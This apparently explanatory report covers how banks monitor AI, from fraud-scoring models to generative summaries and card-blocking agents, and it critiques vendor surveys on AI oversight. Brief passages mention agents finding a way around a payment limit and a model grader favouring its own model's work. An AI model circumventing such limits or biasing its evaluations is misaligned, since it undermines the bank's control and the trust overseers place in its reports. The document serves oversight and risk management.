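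The headline is wrong, most obviously because 87 of the 166 people in the 72% did not choose kill switches. The 34% of all respondents who did choose them is not the share of banks without one either, because each respondent picked only the weakest of four areas at their bank. The answers are compatible with any share from 0% to 100%. All 230 respondents could work at banks with well-tested kill switches, and 79 of them might still consider this their bank's weakest area. If none of the banks had a kill switch, 151 respondents might still think another area was worse.

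The 72% is also high partly because the question offered only four answers. The two most popular had to total at least 50%, however well prepared the banks were. Wolters Kluwer similarly highlights elsewhere that 82% of respondents named one of three consumer risks. There were four to choose from, so the top three had to total at least 75%.

The American Banker article gives the actual question and both percentages, but its opening line claims that more than a third of US bankers cannot confidently say they have kill switches, which doesn't follow from the answers. Wolters Kluwer also overstates the result with the title "Institutions unprepared to stop or report a failure". It would be accurate to say that a third of US bankers regard kill switches as their bank's weakest area of AI incident response.

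FT Longitude's finding that 42% of banks lack defined kill switches is a better guide because it at least concerns whether banks have them. However, it refers to switches that deactivate models when they cross preset boundaries, so the 42% might include banks whose engineers could shut down any model by hand but which had never written down when they should. Noto introduces the finding by claiming that banks are "letting AI run the show", but only 10% of respondents said AI made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale.

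### Who answered, and how much could they know?

The same bank could give different answers depending on who filled in the form. If its policy requires staff to monitor every agent but nobody has checked the dashboards recently, the chief information officer might honestly report that the bank monitors its agents, while the risk officer chasing the overdue reviews might honestly report that it doesn't.

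The surveys questioned people in different jobs. New Relic and Splunk asked technical staff, IBM asked the people who check risks, and Deloitte's cross-industry respondents ranged from directors to chief executives and their peers. Wolters Kluwer's respondents worked in credit risk, compliance, fair lending, regulatory reporting and several other fields, with each role making up less than 10% of the total. Some apparent differences between banks in the results are probably due to the respondents' different jobs.

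People also interpret words like "mature" and "effective" generously. In the Splunk survey, 58% said they were effective at detecting AI hallucinations, while 56% said they could not measure things like response quality. If both are shares of all respondents, at least 14% said both. According to daily.dev's summary of Elastic's *State of Observability in Financial Services 2026*, 70% of IT leaders rated their monitoring practices as mature or expert, up from 45% a year earlier, but only 6% had implemented observability for language models.

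That 6% is also far below New Relic's 42% for AI applications in the same sector and year. Elastic may have counted only specialised tools that trace prompts and answers, while New Relic may have counted any monitoring of software that includes AI. If so, a bank that records whether its chatbot is online, but not whether its answers are true, would be included in New Relic's figure but not in Elastic's.

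Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* reports that 18% of banks were fully confident in their AI governance and controls. FT Longitude found the same share with fully operational governance, but the two groups may be different sorts of bank. Confidence is weak evidence of monitoring, since a bank may be confident because it hasn't looked closely at its agents, and may lose that confidence when it starts to look and finds problems.

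No bank supervisor ran any of these surveys. A supervisor could require every large bank to answer, define "monitoring" in the questionnaire, and ask to see the action logs of a few agents. A company that surveys volunteers can at most define the term.

### Why do estimates of agent use vary so much?

Estimates of agent use are nearly 80% of banks in Moody's survey, 41% of banks in FT Longitude's, and 21% of financial firms in Deloitte's cross-industry survey.

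Much of this comes from how much use each survey counts as adoption. Deloitte's 21% is the share of financial firms that use agents at least moderately. Its chart appears to show another 50% with minimal use and 29% with none, so counting minimal use would raise the adoption rate to 71%. Deloitte's summary uses the same number for something else, saying that 71% of firms plan to deploy agents within two years. According to the chart, that is the share that expects at least moderate use by then, and most of those firms presumably have an agent already.

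Wolters Kluwer infers that the vast majority of institutions are already deploying agents or planning to, but its evidence is weaker. It asked bankers where agents posed the greatest risk because of automation without enough human control, and 13% chose "No deployment yet" instead of naming a business area. A banker can have an opinion about where agents would be most dangerous even if their institution has none, so the 87% who named an area may not all work at institutions that use agents.

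Banks also differ in what they count as an agent. Noto reports that the Swiss bank UBS has given employees more than 12,700 personal AI agents, whereas JPMorgan restricts outside agents' access to its systems because of security concerns. A hypothetical bank might closely monitor ten agents that handle customer accounts but not individually monitor 12,700 personal assistants. Its monitoring coverage would be 100% if it counted only the first group and under 0.1% if it counted both. Neither number would be much use to a risk committee, which needs to know what the assistants can access and whether they can act without their owner.

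Comparing a use figure with a governance figure can give strange results under these definitions. In Deloitte's cross-industry survey, slightly more firms reported a mature model for governing agents (23%) than at least moderate use of them (21%). Some of the 23% may have sensibly written their rules before deploying any agents. Others may have few agents and an untested policy. The survey was also a year old by the autumn of 2026, and most of these firms were only starting to try agents when they answered it, so the figures may be out of date.

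### What do the sponsors gain?

Nearly every company behind these surveys sells products meant to address the problem it reports. New Relic, Splunk, Dynatrace and Elastic sell monitoring tools, and IBM advertises its governance software on the page about its survey.

The survey's timing was especially convenient for SAS. Its governance product, AI Navigator, reached Microsoft's marketplace on 8 October, according to SAS's list of press releases (SAS, 2026). Two weeks later, SAS announced the survey it had commissioned with Microsoft, which found that banks' governance was not keeping pace with their use of AI. When SAS (2026) introduced AI Navigator in April, it said the product would help firms compile an AI inventory and govern both models and agents. SAS also sells banks software with drift detection, which only 19% of them have in real time.

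In SAS's *75% of banks to invest in risk technology transformation amid unyielding headwinds*, FT Longitude describes itself as a "specialist thought leadership agency" that helps clients influence their audience, whereas Noto calls it the Financial Times' research arm. The agency's clients pay for findings that attract attention, though its work for SAS may still be competent.

A sponsor can get a useful result from accurate numbers by choosing the questions and the headline. SAS published three very different headlines about banks in 2026, and each gives a bank a reason to buy governance software. SAS's *Study* (2026), released in February with the research firm IDC, was headed "Only 11% of banks have cracked the code on trustworthy AI", although banking came first among the four sectors in the study. IT Finanzmagazin's *SAS-Studie* (2026) reported in September that banks were ahead on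 AI governance and that those promoting trustworthy AI gained most from their investments. The warning about the 18% followed in October. All three can be true, since banks can be ahead of insurers and governments and still fall short of a high standard.

New Relic sells monitoring tools, so it would benefit from a large gap between agents and other AI. It had little reason to understate the gap, which makes its four-point figure slightly more believable. The same argument doesn't support the 22% figure, because that number would help sell monitoring tools.

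### What do the surveys establish together?

The best-supported conclusion is that many financial firms do not monitor their AI closely once it is running. Engineers, risk officers and executives all report this, as do respondents to Deloitte's bank survey. The surveys' sponsors share an interest in finding a problem, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be. Still, question wording alone seems unlikely to have produced all the low figures, particularly as respondents had some reason to make their employers look good.

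There is much less evidence that monitoring is worse for agents than for other AI. Both direct comparisons found lower coverage for agents, by four points in one and 15 in the other, which is some reason to believe in a gap. But neither publishes results for firms that definitely have agents, and among those firms the gap could be smaller, absent or reversed.

For a bank deciding whether to worry, the 22% matters more than the size of the gap, although New Relic has an interest in the figure and its base is unclear. If it is even roughly right, a substantial minority of financial firms have software that can take actions and don't monitor what it does. That would be a problem for their customers even if the firms neglected their older models just as badly.

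## How do banks monitor traditional models?

Banks monitor a traditional model by comparing its current inputs, scores and results with a record of how it behaved at approval, and they act when the difference grows too large. The standard account of this method is *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. SR 11-7 covers quantitative models in general, including those that value securities or measure risk, and the same routine works for the machine-learning score in the card-payment example.

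### The baseline

Before the bank releases its fraud model, validators test it on payments that the developers did not use to build it, ideally including some from a later period. The results become the baseline, which shows how many payments fall into each score band, how much fraud each band contains, and where the model performs badly.

The bank should also set its limits for acceptable performance at this point. The Financial Stability Board prefers institutions to fix thresholds before they see the results, presumably because a team facing a deadline can usually justify accepting a disappointing result.

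In one of the Board's case studies, a large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business and found that it did not consistently outperform the existing non-AI model. The training data also differed from the data the model would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

### Checks on inputs

A fraud model can fail even if no one changes it. Suppose the bank's app stops sending the customer's device number after an update, and the model treats a missing number as an unfamiliar device. Honest customers' fraud scores would suddenly rise.

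To catch such faults, staff check that the incoming data are still accurate, complete and suited to the model. The OCC (2011) calls this "process verification", which also includes making sure that only approved people can change the model's code and that the bank logs every change. Staff should also watch for inputs near the edge of the range in which the model works. A model trained on payments of up to £2,000 may be unreliable when scoring one of £20,000.

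### Checks on scores

The bank can check the scores immediately, long before it knows which payments were fraudulent. A common tool is the population stability index, which compares the share of payments now in each score band with the share at validation. It is the sum, over all the bands, of

(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that 50% of payments had low scores at validation, 30% had middling scores and 20% had high ones, and that the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

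| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

The two factors always have the same sign, so a fall in one band cannot cancel a rise in another. The total of 0.063 is below the usual alert level of 0.1, so the bank would get no alert even though the share of high scores has risen by half.

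The 0.1 level is an industry convention that neither the 2011 guidance nor its 2026 replacement prescribes. It is also not a test of statistical significance. If nothing has changed and the baseline sample is very large, chance produces an average index of about (number of bands − 1) ÷ (number of new cases). With ten bands and 100 payments, that average is 0.09, almost enough for an alert. With three bands and 100,000 payments, the average is 0.00002, so a reading of 0.063 would reflect a real change. The bank would still have to judge whether the change mattered.

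The index is also insensitive to changes in small bands, which is a problem in fraud detection, where the riskiest band might hold just 0.1% of payments. If that share tripled to 0.3%, the investigators' queue could triple too, but the index would rise by only about 0.002. A bank therefore needs a separate limit on the number of alerts.

Banks can also run a second, "challenger" model alongside the one in use and investigate where their scores differ. The OCC's *Model Risk Management*, a handbook for bank examiners that predates the 2026 changes, describes this method. The comparison is especially useful for a bank that buys its fraud score from a vendor and cannot inspect the code. But the models may agree and still be wrong, since both could have learned from the same out-of-date frauds.

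Investigators also provide a second opinion when they overrule the model's score. If they overrule it often, or if their decisions regularly turn out better than the model's, the OCC sees this as a sign that the model may need rebuilding.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

A model can be inaccurate even when its index is stable, because the index contains no information about which payments were fraudulent. If the bank scores 100,000 payments in May and 100,000 in June, with the same split between bands, the index will be stable even if the model missed more fraud in June.

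| Score band | Payments each month | Predicted frauds | Actual frauds, May | Actual frauds, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40,000 | 40 | 80 | 400 |
| Middle | 30,000 | 150 | 300 | 240 |
| High | 30,000 | 600 | 1,200 | 150 |
| Total | 100,000 | 790 | 1,580 | 790 |

The index is 0.063 in both months, but the model has gone wrong in two different ways.

In May, every band had twice as much fraud as the model predicted. The model's calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, was therefore poor, but its discrimination, the ability to rank fraudulent payments above honest ones, did not change. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC for May, calculated from these three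 bands, is 0.76, the same as if the predictions had been correct.

In June, the total number of frauds was exactly as predicted, but most were in the low and middle bands, so a bank that checked only the total would have missed the problem. The AUC fell to 0.43, which is worse than picking payments at random. Perhaps fraudsters had learned what a low-risk payment looks like.

Even a good model will not predict the exact number of frauds every month. If frauds were independent, the total would be within about 55 of the predicted 790 in 95% of months (1.96 × √790), so May's 1,580 is far outside the range. But one gang with a list of stolen cards can commit hundreds of frauds, so the bank should allow for more variation. The OCC calls comparing forecasts with later outcomes "back-testing", and warns that even a well-designed back-test can be hard to interpret.

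### Late and missing outcomes

Customers may take weeks to notice and dispute a charge, so the latest month's fraud count is always too low at first. To avoid mistaking this for an improvement, the bank can compare monthly counts taken after the same delay, such as 60 days.

Loan predictions take much longer to check. A bank whose model predicts default within a year may approve thousands of bad loans before it can properly test the first predictions. The OCC therefore asks banks to supplement back-tests with early-warning measures that start soon after launch. One such measure could be the share of borrowers who miss their first payment. A rise in that share is a useful warning, but the bank still needs the full back-test because some of those borrowers will catch up and others will default later.

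A lender can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose it approves only applicants whose predicted risk of default is below 5%. If the model underestimates the risk of those applicants, the lender will eventually see more defaults than predicted. But if the model wrongly gives a reliable applicant a risk of 8%, the lender rejects her and never discovers the mistake. Ordinary outcome testing can miss this kind of mistake indefinitely, and retraining the model only on approved loans may carry it into the next version.

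A lender could approve a small random sample of applicants whose predicted risk is just above the 5% limit and track how they repay, though it would have to accept some losses. It could also look up how rejected applicants repaid other lenders. That costs less, but the other loans may have had different terms, and some applicants will not have found a loan anywhere. Blocked card payments are easier to check because the bank can ask the customer whether the payment was genuine, though the customer may not reply.

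### When a model misses its limits

A bank's policy can specify how often staff test a model, how accurate it must be and what they must do if it deteriorates, according to the FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), an examination module from the US deposit insurer. If the fraud model fell slightly below its required accuracy, the fraud team might have to investigate within a week. A larger shortfall might go straight to the independent risk function, which under the 2011 guidance should have the authority to restrict a model's use. Senior managers and the board would then see the model in their regular reports on underperforming models.

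How a bank fixes a model depends on what has failed. For May's problem, the bank could recalibrate the model by doubling its predicted fraud rates, which wouldn't change how it ranks payments. June's problem would need a new model, because rescaling can't fix a ranking that no longer works. While building one, the bank might apply an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's inputs or outputs, such as raising the score of every late-night electronics purchase. The OCC warns banks against using overlays as an excuse not to improve the model.

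Before replacing the model, the bank should test the old and adjusted versions against the same real outcomes. If the adjusted version does no better, it needs more work. It may be impractical to withdraw the old model immediately, because the bank cannot leave card payments unscreened, but the challenger can sometimes replace it temporarily.

### What changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of its efforts to reduce unnecessary burden on banks.

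The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the core of the method for traditional models but excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks should check whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change. They should also compare outputs with real outcomes, including for models they buy from vendors. If a model no longer performs as expected, the bank may need to adjust it, apply an overlay or rebuild it. An effective monitoring plan may also include procedures for responding to problems and regular reassessment of the model's known limitations.

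The most important difference for monitoring is probably that SR 26-2 sets no fixed minimum frequency. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year. Now the frequency and scope of monitoring reports depend on the type of model, its materiality and the availability of new data or methods. For a model it considers immaterial, a bank may only need to identify the model and monitor its performance and any conditions that could make it material. The regulators also dropped the passages on analysing overrides and using early-warning measures.

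This flexibility makes sense because models need very different amounts of attention. A yearly review was always far too slow for card fraud models and may have been excessive for a minor forecasting tool. But the annual minimum gave banks a regular chance to notice that a supposedly minor model had become important. SR 26-2 leaves banks to arrange such checks themselves, and regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance. Regulators can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management.

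### Five assumptions

The 2011 approach largely takes for granted that a validated model produces stable outputs between reviews, as Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue. Their main concern is agentic AI, but traditional models can cause trouble here too. The method works best under five conditions:

1. The model is fixed. Until someone deliberately changes it, the model in use is the one that validators tested. A fraud model that continually retrains itself on new payments moves away from its baseline, and the Financial Stability Board wants such models to receive more frequent monitoring and extra checks for bias where needed.
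2. The output is defined. Every payment receives a score on the same scale, so the bank can sort the scores into bands and count them.
3. The use is known. Validators approved the score for stopping suspicious payments. If another department starts using it to decide whose account to close, the original tests say little about whether those decisions are sound.
4. The outcome is observable. The bank eventually learns whether a payment was fraudulent or a borrower defaulted, which is only partly true when it blocks payments or rejects applicants.
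5. Change is slow enough for periodic review. A monthly report protects the bank only if little can go wrong within a month, and fraudsters may need just a few days to find a weakness.

### Coverage is incomplete even for traditional models

In Deloitte's bank survey, 61% of respondents reported lifecycle risk monitoring for traditional AI. Few of the rest can have said no because their bank had no traditional AI to monitor, which is a likelier reason for saying no about agents. The survey's other weaknesses still apply, and some respondents may have said no because their bank monitors its important models closely but its minor ones hardly at all. Even so, the figure suggests that lifecycle monitoring of traditional AI is far from universal, although the method is well established.

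Regulators have not published figures that would show how well banks monitor traditional models in practice. The OCC's handbook suggests that banks' internal reports could count models with overdue validations and models in use without validation, but it gives no totals for either group. Missing validation is different from missing monitoring, but a bank that never validated a model may have no reliable baseline for monitoring it.

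The validation workload is also growing. In a survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, cited in McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, annual validation volumes had risen by more than 10% over the past year. About 80% of the banks expected more models to need validation in the year ahead. McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises banks, estimates that automation can cut validation time by 30% to 50%.

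Some banks are saving time by validating their lower-risk models only after a trigger, such as a fall in accuracy, instead of on a schedule. This makes monitoring more important for those models, because a bank that misses the trigger will not validate the model.

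## What changes when the system generates content?

When generative AI drafts a summary of the £900 card payment for the investigator, the bank can no longer monitor the system just by comparing predictions with outcomes. Even if the customer confirms the fraud, the bank does not know whether the summary described her last phone call correctly.

A generative system is also less fixed than a traditional one. If someone changes the prompt from "summarise the account history" to "summarise the suspicious activity", the summaries may start to leave out facts that favour the customer, even though the model is the same. The provider may also change the model without any action by the bank.

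A case can be summarised acceptably in more than one way, but some summaries contain clear errors. The grading instructions in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) list ten kinds of error in summaries of financial texts, such as attributing a fact to the wrong party, dropping a "not", confusing the order of events and inventing a cause. A bank can adapt this list and decide which errors are serious, for example any that could change the investigator's decision. Reviewers then record whether each summary contains a serious error, yes or no, and the bank can count the results.

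### How common are the errors?

One of the few figures from a live financial service comes from *K-FinHallu* (2026), a study of hallucinations in Korean finance. Assessors reviewed 2,265 answers from a service that used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and passes them to the language model. They flagged 960 answers for various faults, including reliance on outdated documents. Experts inspected 434 of these and confirmed hallucinations in 224, or 52%. If the same share of the other flagged answers contained hallucinations, the total would be about 22% of all the answers reviewed.

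The true hallucination rate could range from 10%, if none of the 526 uninspected answers contained a hallucination, to 33%, if all of them did. Any hallucinations that the assessors failed to flag would raise the rate further.

Two other studies are closer to the card example. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a study of alerts about possible money laundering, a language model without document retrieval had a numerical error rate of 11% and cited nonexistent policies at a rate of 14%. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), researchers asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 to draft money-laundering reports. The models coped with simple cases, but when a case involved several people and a long transaction history, they invented interactions and transactions, even when told to add nothing. Investigators then spent the time they had saved on checking and correcting the drafts. Newer models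 may do better, and the researchers had some reason to stress the failures because they were proposing their own system as the remedy.

### Rerunning a fixed test set

To find out whether a change has made the summaries worse, a bank can keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun it:

1. Staff collect a few hundred closed case files, including ordinary ones, complicated ones and ones that the tool has previously got wrong.
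2. Investigators list the facts that a summary of each file must include and the mistakes it must not make.
3. The tool summarises every file several times, and reviewers score the results to create a baseline.
4. After a change, staff repeat the test, compare the results file by file, and hold back the change if serious errors exceed a limit set in advance.

Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), researchers at the consultancy Prometeia, would apply this rule to any new model, prompt template, document-search component or safety filter. They point out in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that a newer model can score higher on public benchmarks and still refuse different requests or become more sensitive to wording.

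The tool has to summarise each file several times because the same input can produce different outputs. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models 16 times in each condition on financial tasks. Even with temperature (the setting that controls randomness) set to zero, the largest model had a consistency of 12.5%, with a 95% interval of 3.5% to 36%, while the two smallest produced identical output every time. The researchers conclude that small models suit regulated work better, but they tested only five models, and one of the two top performers came from IBM, their employer.

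Identical wording is also a poor measure of quality. A tool can repeat the same mistake 16 times, and two differently worded summaries can both be right. Khatchadourian and Franco's second measure is more useful because it compares the citations and numbers in each pair of outputs. But it allows numbers to differ by 5%, which is too loose for a fraud file. A £900 payment could become £940 and still pass.

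A fixed test set may be too small to reveal a rise in serious errors. If the true rate doubled from 1% to 2%, a set of 300 cases would on average show six errors instead of three, which could easily be chance. Developers may also adjust the prompt until the system passes these particular cases. The bank can limit this by regularly adding new cases while keeping the original ones for comparison.

### Expert review of a random sample

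The test set contains old cases, so the bank also needs to check the summaries that investigators are using now. Experts can draw a random sample and compare each summary with the full record.

Suppose they check 300 summaries and find no serious errors. If the true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that probability to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01,

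so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. (A quick approximation is 3 divided by the sample size.) If the bank produces 50,000 summaries a year, the clean sample is still compatible with about 500 serious errors. To lower that number to 50, the experts would have to check about 3,000 summaries and find nothing wrong with any of them.

Even this upper bound assumes that the experts notice every serious error in the summaries they check. If they notice only 80%, the bound rises to about 1.2%, or roughly 620 errors.

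A random sample also contains few unusual cases. If one case in ten involves several people, 300 summaries will include about 30 such cases, and finding no errors in those 30 only shows that their error rate is probably below 10%. The tests in *Co-Investigator AI* suggest that models fail most on complicated cases, so the bank should sample these more heavily. It must then weight the results to get a fair estimate of the error rate across all cases.

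Experts should score accuracy and completeness separately, because a model can be good at one and not the other. In a blinded test for *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), evaluators scored generated explanations of 20 alerts from 1 to 5. The alerts concerned money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The most accurate model scored 4.20 for factual accuracy, while the most complete one mentioned more warning signs but was less accurate. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test could not show whether the models would make an honest customer look guilty.

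### Checking claims against the records

Software can check far more summaries than experts can. It splits a summary into claims, such as "the customer reported the card lost on Tuesday", finds the relevant record for each, and checks whether the record supports the claim. Ordinary code can match amounts and dates, but checking other claims usually requires a language model.

*FinGround* (2026) describes a four-week pilot of this method, in which 24 analysts at a financial firm submitted 1,847 queries about company filings. The system wrongly flagged sound claims at a rate of 6.1% and missed errors at a rate of 3.8%. The true miss rate may be higher, because the reported rate includes only the misses that analysts noticed. The researchers describe the pilot as uncontrolled and the rates as imprecise.

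Because these checks start from the summary, they cannot detect a fact that it leaves out. To catch a missing phone call, the bank has to list the important facts in the records and look for each one in the summary.

### Filters, corrections and complaints

An input filter inspects text before it reaches the model, and might remove card numbers or block a customer message that seems to contain hidden instructions. An output filter inspects the result, and might stop a summary that lacks a required field or contains another customer's account number. Most filters will miss a false sentence that is well written, but the number of items they block is still useful for monitoring. If the output filter normally stops ten summaries a day and suddenly stops 200, the bank should find out whether the model, the cases or the filter has changed.

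Investigators also produce evidence when they correct a draft. The bank can store each draft next to the version the investigator filed, and count corrections of fact separately from corrections of style. In the *FinGround* pilot, analysts overrode the system at a steady weekly rate of 5.8% to 6.3%. A steady rate could mean that quality and attention were both stable, or that quality was falling while tired users caught a smaller share of the errors. To distinguish between these, experts can recheck some outputs that users left unchanged.

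Customer complaints are less useful for finding errors in case summaries than in chatbot answers, because customers read the answers but never see the summaries. If a false sentence in a summary leads the bank to block a customer's card, she will complain about the blocked card, and someone then has to trace the decision back to that sentence.

### Using a second model as a grader

A bank can also have a second language model read every summary and flag those that seem to contain an error. The share it flags is not the true error rate, because the grader misses some errors and flags some sound summaries. Statisticians worked out a correction for imperfect medical tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. They estimate the share of correct answers. For the share of errors, the formula is

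true error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the share of real errors that the grader catches and specificity is the share of sound summaries that it clears. If the grader flags 6% of summaries, catches 80% of errors and clears 97% of sound summaries, the estimated true rate is

(0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 3.9%.

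In a batch of 10,000 summaries, for example, about 390 contain errors, and the grader catches 312 of them. It also wrongly flags about 288 of the 9,610 sound summaries, so nearly half of its 600 flags are false alarms. The correction estimates the total number of errors but does not identify the 78 that the grader missed.

The bank has to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, and small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose experts label 100 summaries with errors and 100 sound ones, and the grader then marks 50,000. Under the method of Lee and colleagues, the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from 0% to about 7%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound summaries, which are used to measure specificity. A specificity of 96% instead of 97% would lower the estimated error rate from 3.9% to 2.6%. With 1,000 sound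 summaries, the interval narrows to 2.4% to 5.3%. A bank with few errors should therefore spend most of its experts' time labelling sound summaries.

The correction is almost useless when the grader is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If the grader caught 50% of errors and cleared 55% of sound summaries, the denominator would be 0.05 (0.50 + 0.55 − 1), and a one-point change in the flag rate would move the estimate by 20 points.

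### How reliable are graders on financial tasks?

Several recent studies compared model graders with human experts or known answers. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) and *Fin-RATE* (2026) used questions about US company filings. In *ICBCBench* (2026), the graders assessed financial research reports. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) had a model grade complex financial spreadsheets that AI agents had built.

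| Study | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Detection* | Grader missed 5.3% to 46.8% of errors, depending on their type | The answers came from a benchmark, not a live service |
| *Fin-RATE* | Weighted panel of graders agreed with humans 88.8% to 90.5% of the time | Researchers chose the weights to maximise agreement |
| *ICBCBench* | Graders agreed with experts on which of two reports was better in 72.9% of comparisons; scores differed by 12.2 points on average | Researchers first filtered out inconsistent human ratings |
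| Krumdick and colleagues | Correlation with expert scores rose from 0.20 to 0.62 with a detailed marking scheme | Experts graded only 10 of the 25 tasks |

The high agreement in some rows does not show that a grader is good at finding errors. In the worked example, 96.1% of the summaries are sound, so a grader that never flagged anything would agree with the experts about 96.1% of the time. The grader that catches 80% of the errors would agree 96.3% of the time, so a bank that looked only at agreement could barely tell the two apart.

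The wide range in the first row also makes the correction uncertain. If a grader's sensitivity on the bank's summaries could be anywhere in that range, the 3.9% estimate could be anywhere from 3.3% to 6.0%. The estimate would also change if the mix of errors changed. Surprisingly, the grader in this study was worse at catching large rewrites than subtle edits, so the errors a grader misses are not necessarily the small ones.

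Krumdick and colleagues found that their grader scored AI-built spreadsheets higher than experts did, even when it had the marking scheme, and saw signs that it favoured its own model's work. A bank should therefore choose a grader from a different model family than the one that writes the summaries. Adding more graders helps less than it might seem. *From Tokens to Semantics* ran GPT-4.1 twice and counted a summary as faulty if either run flagged it. If a grader catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 3% of sound summaries, two runs with independent mistakes would catch 96% of errors but wrongly flag about 6% of sound summaries. Two runs of the same model probably miss many of the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

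Someone also has to act on the grader's findings. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's food-ordering agent in *Catching One in Five*. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader noted suspected bugs in 125, but the company had connected the gate only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so the notes had no effect. The correction would not have helped either, because when the flag rate is zero, it gives an estimate of zero or less whatever the true rate is.

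### Provider updates and version pinning

Many banks rent their language model from an outside provider, so a test result is useful only while the provider keeps supplying the same model. Version pinning means requesting a named release instead of the newest one. When a new release appears, the bank can run its test set on both versions, compare the summaries and switch when it is ready. It should also recalibrate the grader if the grader's model has changed.

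A bank cannot pin a model version forever, because providers retire old versions, and a bank that waits until the deadline may have to switch before it finishes testing. A pinned model can also behave differently if the provider's servers change. Khatchadourian and Franco cite Anthropic's September 2025 report that an error in the software that selects the model's words caused random anomalies in Claude's output. They also cite a Thinking Machines Lab experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to a large model with temperature at zero produced 80 different answers because of the way servers group requests into batches.

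A bank can ask in its contract for advance notice of changes the provider plans. Some large banks in a case study by the Financial Stability Board use such clauses and also reassess outside systems periodically. To detect unannounced changes, a bank could rerun 20 or 30 test cases every day. A set that small would miss a slight decline but should catch a sudden one, such as summaries that stop mentioning dates.

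### Unapproved tools

These checks do not cover tools the bank does not know about. An investigator might paste a customer's account history into a public chatbot and copy the summary into the case file. The bank would have no record of the prompt, no test results for the model and perhaps no control over what happens to the customer's data. This is much easier than it was with traditional models, because anyone with a browser can use a generative tool.

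Network logs can show visits to public chatbots, and data-protection software can block staff from pasting account numbers into them. Neither helps much if an employee retypes the details on a personal phone. Giving staff an approved tool that works well is probably at least as effective, since they then have little reason to use a public one.

Vendors can also introduce unapproved AI by adding a summary feature to software the bank already uses. Banks in the Financial Stability Board's case study watch vendors' release notes for such additions. Staff may also use an approved tool for an unapproved purpose, for example if investigators start writing letters to customers with the summary tool. Reviewing a sample of prompts would reveal this, and the bank could then test the new use or stop it.

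### What carries over from traditional monitoring

The routine of setting a baseline, fixing limits in advance, looking for change and responding to it also works for generative AI, and some of the measurements can be reused unchanged. For example, the population stability index can show whether case files have become longer or more of them are in another language. Either change could make the summaries worse.

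A bank can measure accuracy in the usual way for any part of the output that has a fixed form. If the tool recommends whether to escalate a case, the bank can compare its recommendations with the investigators' final findings. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, the language model without retrieval caught 60% of the alerts that needed escalation, but only 31% of the alerts it escalated needed escalation. It performed worse overall than the traditional machine-learning models in the test. The two kinds of system could be compared only because they produced the same kind of answer.

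The bank can also test whether the summaries help by providing them for a random half of its cases. It could then compare the two halves on how long investigators take and how often later evidence shows that they were wrong. This would measure the investigator and the tool together, so it could miss bad summaries whose errors a careful investigator catches. But it would show whether the tool improves investigations, which is presumably why the bank bought it.

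## What has to be watched when the system acts?

Once a system can itself block the card, the bank has to monitor its actions as well as its text. Staff need to know which records the agent opened, which tools it used and what changed in other systems as a result.

In an article on agentic AI in banking, Deloitte compares the risks of agents with those of traditional and generative AI. Agents make some old risks worse, because one reasoning error can lead to many actions before anyone notices. They can also fail in ways that a fraud-scoring model cannot, such as finding a way around a payment limit or repeating a task for hours.

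Deloitte found over 350 risks linked to autonomous behaviour among the more than 1,700 entries in the MIT AI Risk Database. Each entry describes a possible harm, so the count doesn't show how often agents fail or whether they fail more often than other AI.

### One card case, step by step

Suppose the agent is allowed to read the customer's account, message her and block her card. The table lists what the bank should record as the agent handles the £900 payment.

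| Step | In this case | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A fraud alert arrives, and the agent's standing instructions are to find out whether the customer made the payment | The exact text, its source and the version of the standing instructions |
| Plan | Compare the device, ask the customer, then block the card or close the alert | The planned steps and any later change to them |
| Data read | Three months of payments and a list of known devices | Each record and field opened, and whose it was |
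| Tool call | A request to send a text message | The tool, phone number, message and time |
| Permission used | The agent's login to the messaging system | Which login, what it allows and who granted it |
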